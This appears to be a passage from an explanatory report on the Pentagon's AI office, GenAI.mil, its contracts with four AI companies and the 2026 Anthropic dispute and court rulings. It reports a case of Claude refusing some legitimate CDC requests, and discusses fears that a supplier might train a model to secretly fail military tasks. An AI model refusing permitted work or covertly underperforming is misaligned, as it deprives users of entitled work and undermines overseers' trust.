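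There was also a reasonable case for the order. A former official told Breaking Defense that it could be good news if it meant AI was becoming part of the department's ordinary work, since every service now had its own AI organisation. But the official thought a research office was an odd place from which to deploy technology quickly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, in January 2026, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, compared AI to electricity, which many different systems need. He said the Pentagon was trying to turn the CDAO from a clearing house for all AI programmes into an organisation focused on data. If that is the aim, the office has less need for a chief who ranks with the under secretaries, but it still needs enough authority to make the services share their data, which they have often been reluctant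 to do.

### GenAI.mil

The first big product after the move was GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's workforce access to commercial AI models. Michael described the plan to reporters on 8 December 2025, the day before the site's launch. *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) reports that he wanted to put AI in front of some or all of the Pentagon's 3 million users within days or weeks and let them learn by using it. He expected them to use it for office work, intelligence analysis, and military tasks such as logistics, planning and simulation. Engineers from the CDAO would help units use the tools.

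The approach was very different from Matty's in Pittsburgh, where the Army trained its own specialists and built its own prototypes. Michael argued that consumers had little access to AI when the Pentagon created the CDAO, but four companies were now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The office's job was to get their products into the department. Stanley (2026) similarly told Congress the following May that the office should use the private sector's technology instead of trying to compete with it. Leading AI companies had raised more than $120 billion in 2025.

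GenAI.mil launched with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. It is authorized to handle data up to Impact Level 5, the department's highest cloud security level for sensitive but unclassified information. Staff can give it an internal planning document, but not a secret intelligence report. Since much intelligence work involves classified material, the first version was mainly useful for office work, although Michael had talked about offering AI at several levels of classification.

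More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors have access to the site. Officials often cite that figure, but it doesn't measure how many people use the tools or how often.

Google was the only provider on the site for almost nine months. ChatGPT and Grok, both cleared for the same level of data, joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The military version of ChatGPT offers chat, file handling, shared projects and custom assistants, and the department expects people to use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work said that staff could use it to set up repeatable tasks such as filling in travel forms. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but the company's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 ended that plan.

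Matty was still in charge of the CDAO when GenAI.mil opened, and the office's timeline credits the CDAO with the launch. But the available evidence does not show that he came up with the site or directed the work. His office had awarded contracts to OpenAI in June and to Google, Anthropic and xAI in July, before Michael took control, but Michael did not explain how those contracts would support the plan. Vincent's report of Michael's briefing did not mention Matty.

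### Whether the move slowed AI down

In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, by then the office's acting second-in-command, answered critics of the August order in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move had made AI "more prominent" in the department and allowed the office to work much faster. His most concrete example was that the office no longer had to run its own business office, so it could concentrate on delivering technology. Mapes was defending an arrangement he helped to run, just as Plumb had defended the one she led, so the dates are a better guide than either account.

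| Promise | When it was due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Department-wide AI strategy | Mid-October 2025 | Released in January 2026 |
| First model for the workforce | "Days or weeks" after 8 December 2025 | Gemini, 9 December 2025 |
| Models from other companies | "Soon" after the December launch | ChatGPT and Grok, 31 August 2026 |
| Seven "pace-setting projects" | Assigned in January 2026 | One in use by May 2026 |

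The timeline partly supports both sides. Plumb and Horowitz had warned that the department would treat AI as a research project, yet less than four months after the order it offered a commercial model to its entire workforce. But the strategy came out about three months after the deadline, though Michael may have given Feinberg a draft on time. Models from other companies took much longer than officials had suggested. The only pace-setting project in use by May was GenAI.mil, which had opened before the strategy assigned it. The office had only recently invited companies to submit proposals for another of the projects, Swarm Forge, which pairs people with machines.

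Shanahan's worry about the combatant commands has not come true for every command, since the office's 2026 project on AI agents was with the Indo-Pacific command. But the critics cared most about software that commanders can rely on in a war, which is harder to deliver than a chatbot for unclassified documents. The office might also have opened GenAI.mil just as quickly under Feinberg. So far, the fear that AI would disappear into a research department looks exaggerated, but Mapes's claim that the move itself sped up the work remains unproven.

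### The move to Golden Dome

On 17 December 2025, eight days after GenAI.mil opened, DefenseScoop reported that Matty was leaving to work on Golden Dome. The department had notified Congress that week. Golden Dome is meant to stop cruise, ballistic and hypersonic missiles with one layer of satellites and three layers of ground-based defences (Edwards, 2025, *Douglas Matty Leaving CDAO Post to Focus on Golden Dome*). The administration expected it to cost $175 billion and to be ready by 2028. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force runs the programme, which Matty was to support.

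Neither article gave a reason for the move. Matty may have been chosen for his expertise, since he had been an air defence officer and Golden Dome, which must combine satellite and radar data in minutes, needs people who understand both missiles and AI. He may also have been unhappy in a post that had lost rank, or Michael may have wanted someone else to lead the office. A week before the news broke, DefenseScoop asked Michael about Matty's status and the office's future. In the published reply, Michael discussed the office's failure to deliver and its struggle to recruit, but did not mention Matty. That could be a criticism of Matty, but the problems Michael described went back years, and there is no public account of anyone forcing Matty out. It is also unclear what position he took at Golden Dome, so the move may have been a promotion, a sideways step or a quiet removal.

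## The contracts with four AI companies and the later dispute with Anthropic

In June 2025, two months into Matty's tenure, the CDAO awarded OpenAI a contract to build prototypes for the military. A day after the announcement, a CDAO official said more such partnerships were coming, DefenseScoop reported. On 14 July the office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Each of the four contracts was worth up to $200 million.

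OpenAI and Anthropic both received a "prototype other transaction agreement", which lets the Pentagon pay for experimental work without following most of its usual purchasing rules. Each contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, the total would reach $800 million only if the office used every option in all four contracts. The July announcement gave no figure for the money committed at signing. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, while OpenAI's work was due to finish in July 2026, about 13 months after the award.

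The CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", but did not name the areas. Breaking Defense reported that the military had already tried AI agents on staff work. Anthropic said it would help the department work out where frontier models were most useful, build prototypes trained further on military data, and study how adversaries might use AI.

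Matty argued for the contracts in the July announcement, saying that AI was transforming the department's ability to support its troops and stay ahead of its adversaries. He said that fitting commercial products into "an integrated capabilities approach" would speed up the use of advanced AI in combat, intelligence and business systems. This meant buying models that companies had already built and connecting them to the Pentagon's own data and software. The CDAO had begun to do this, with models available through an Army workspace and inside Advana and the Maven Smart System.

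Matty was probably right about speed, but a company that sells a finished model has already shaped how it behaves and may restrict how customers use it. Matty did not discuss this in his statement, and it became the central issue in the dispute with Anthropic.

### Objections to the awards

Some critics thought the office was moving too fast. AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes the researcher Heidy Khlaaf, who said the Pentagon was ignoring known risks and treating commercial use as a reason to speed up. She accepted that some research contracts might not need formal testing, but she thought these did because the office wanted the models for "critical national security challenges", and the military had always required independent checks of suppliers' claims about such systems.

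Khlaaf's concern applied to more than the prototypes the office was buying, because the office was also offering commercial models to military commands for general use. Testing the prototypes before anyone relied on them could therefore address only part of that concern.

The award to xAI was the most surprising. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) pointed out that the company's chatbot, Grok, had recently made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology. The episode caused offence and raised doubts about whether xAI could control its model. The CDAO did not mention the episode in the July announcement or explain how it had compared the four companies' models.

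### What Anthropic allowed

Anthropic's usage limits are unusually well documented because they were disputed in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the department also used, through Anthropic's partners, Claude Gov, a version for national security work.

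Anthropic gave these users more freedom than it gave its ordinary customers. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic had always forbidden them to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

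The government did not treat the limits as a security problem in 2025. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified data in June, and awarded the company the CDAO contract in July. Whether or not it knew, the CDAO chose a supplier whose terms ruled out some military uses.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon accepted the companies' usage limits in the four 2025 contracts themselves. The CDAO did not include the terms in its announcement. The Intercept later sued for records of the military's dealings with all four companies and published its findings in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Some of the terms are now public, but the courts have examined only Anthropic's limits in detail.

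### The demand for "any lawful use"

The department began to press Anthropic in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. It told the company to drop all its usage limits and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Matty was still in office, but the emails in the court record, which start on 4 December, are between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, who by then controlled the CDAO. Matty has no known public position on the dispute.

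On 9 January 2026, after Matty had left, Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers through the department's new AI strategy. In a subsection on "responsible AI" titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

This was a big change in emphasis. The 2020 principles required the department to understand an AI system, test it for a defined use and be able to switch it off, as well as use it legally. Hegseth now associated responsible AI with removing suppliers' restrictions. Directive 3000.09 remained in force, so most autonomous weapons still needed senior officials' approval. But the directive is the department's own policy, which it can rewrite without consulting its suppliers.

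Amodei agreed to drop most of Anthropic's restrictions but defended the two bans. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to mass surveillance partly because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email on 15 January, Amodei said the proposals came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, not from "second-guessing" the department's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

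Two episodes made Michael doubt that he could rely on Anthropic. He said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing press accounts, identifies this as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

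### Ultimatum and sanctions

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company three days to comply.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth | Set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February for accepting "all lawful uses" |
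| 26 February | Amodei | Refused in a public statement |
| 27 February | Trump | Ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out |
| 27 February | Hegseth | Ordered the department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it |
| 2 March | Michael | Set out the alleged risk in a four-page memo |
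| 3 March | Hegseth | Formally imposed the label under two separate laws |
| 5 or 6 March | The department's chief information officer | Ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to supply goods needed for national defence. That threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a supply chain label that treats it as a danger. Michael was also inconsistent. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally imposed the label, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

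The CDAO had awarded the contract, but other officials decided on the sanctions. The chief information officer and the under secretary for acquisition recommended the label based on Michael's memo. It is unclear whether the department cancelled the CDAO's contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after applying the label. However, government lawyers later argued in the California case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

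On 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth announced the sanctions, OpenAI reached a new agreement with the Pentagon on the use of AI in classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with The Department of War* (2026) states that the company asked the Pentagon to make the agreement available to all AI companies. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. Google and xAI have probably accepted the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth required it in every AI contract, but they may have negotiated qualifications.

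### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and the law should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses the executives of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticise the department or decline its business. But he argued that the armed forces cannot be sure what they will be able to do if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

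It is also hard for commanders to plan around a tool that might refuse a task, or to call a company for permission during a battle. Government lawyers cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and it worked with Anthropic to fix the problem. Still, the case shows that a supplier's safeguards can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work.

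Anthropic's best argument is that a model can be unfit for a lawful use. A commander may have the legal right to attack a target, but the software could pick the wrong one. The company that trained the model knows some of its weaknesses better than the customer does. The department has its own tests for autonomous weapons, which Anthropic's ban partly duplicated, but the ban would still have applied if the department had relaxed its rules.

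The argument about surveillance is more contentious. If the law has fallen behind the technology, Congress should update it, and many people would not want a company to set the rules instead. But Anthropic was only refusing to sell its own product for surveillance. It could not stop Congress from legislating or the Pentagon from buying another model.

The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than they appeared in the dispute. Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude for some uses, and the Pentagon could decline to buy it on those terms. The Pentagon also had a reason to ask contractors not to build Claude into military systems, because Claude's limits would then apply to those systems. But this did not justify Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

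### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under one of them. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions challenged in her court on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case. According to the Clearinghouse, the appeals judges thought that possible financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

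The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Anyone may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
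| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The main factual question was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military was using it. On 17 March Michael told Lin's court that the company was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that a deployed model is a fixed copy, which the company can't change or switch off, and that it can't see what users type. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from updates, and government lawyers eventually conceded that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

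That left the possibility that Anthropic would train a future version to fail at certain military tasks. Lin was not persuaded, because the department and its cloud providers test each new version before they use it, and nobody had explained why those tests would miss such a change. She also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, had reportedly begun using Mythos in April. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) found that other agencies wanted it too, but that the White House had not told them whether they could use it.

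Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, took the risk from updates more seriously. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department could not avoid this risk by keeping old versions forever, because it could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought they made no difference under the 2018 law.

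Katsas had a point, since the military needs new models and testing can't rule out every hidden behaviour, but the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic stood out because it had openly refused some uses, which is an odd reason to suspect it of secret sabotage. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law was meant for deliberate, deceptive interference, not for a contractor that was "honest and upfront" about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

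### The position in December 2026

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The department had continued to remove Claude throughout the legal fight. By 10 September, it had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department would soon move the rest.

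Lin's ruling remains important for Anthropic's other business because it covers Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and the company. Any agency may still lawfully choose a different supplier, however.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He noted that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.
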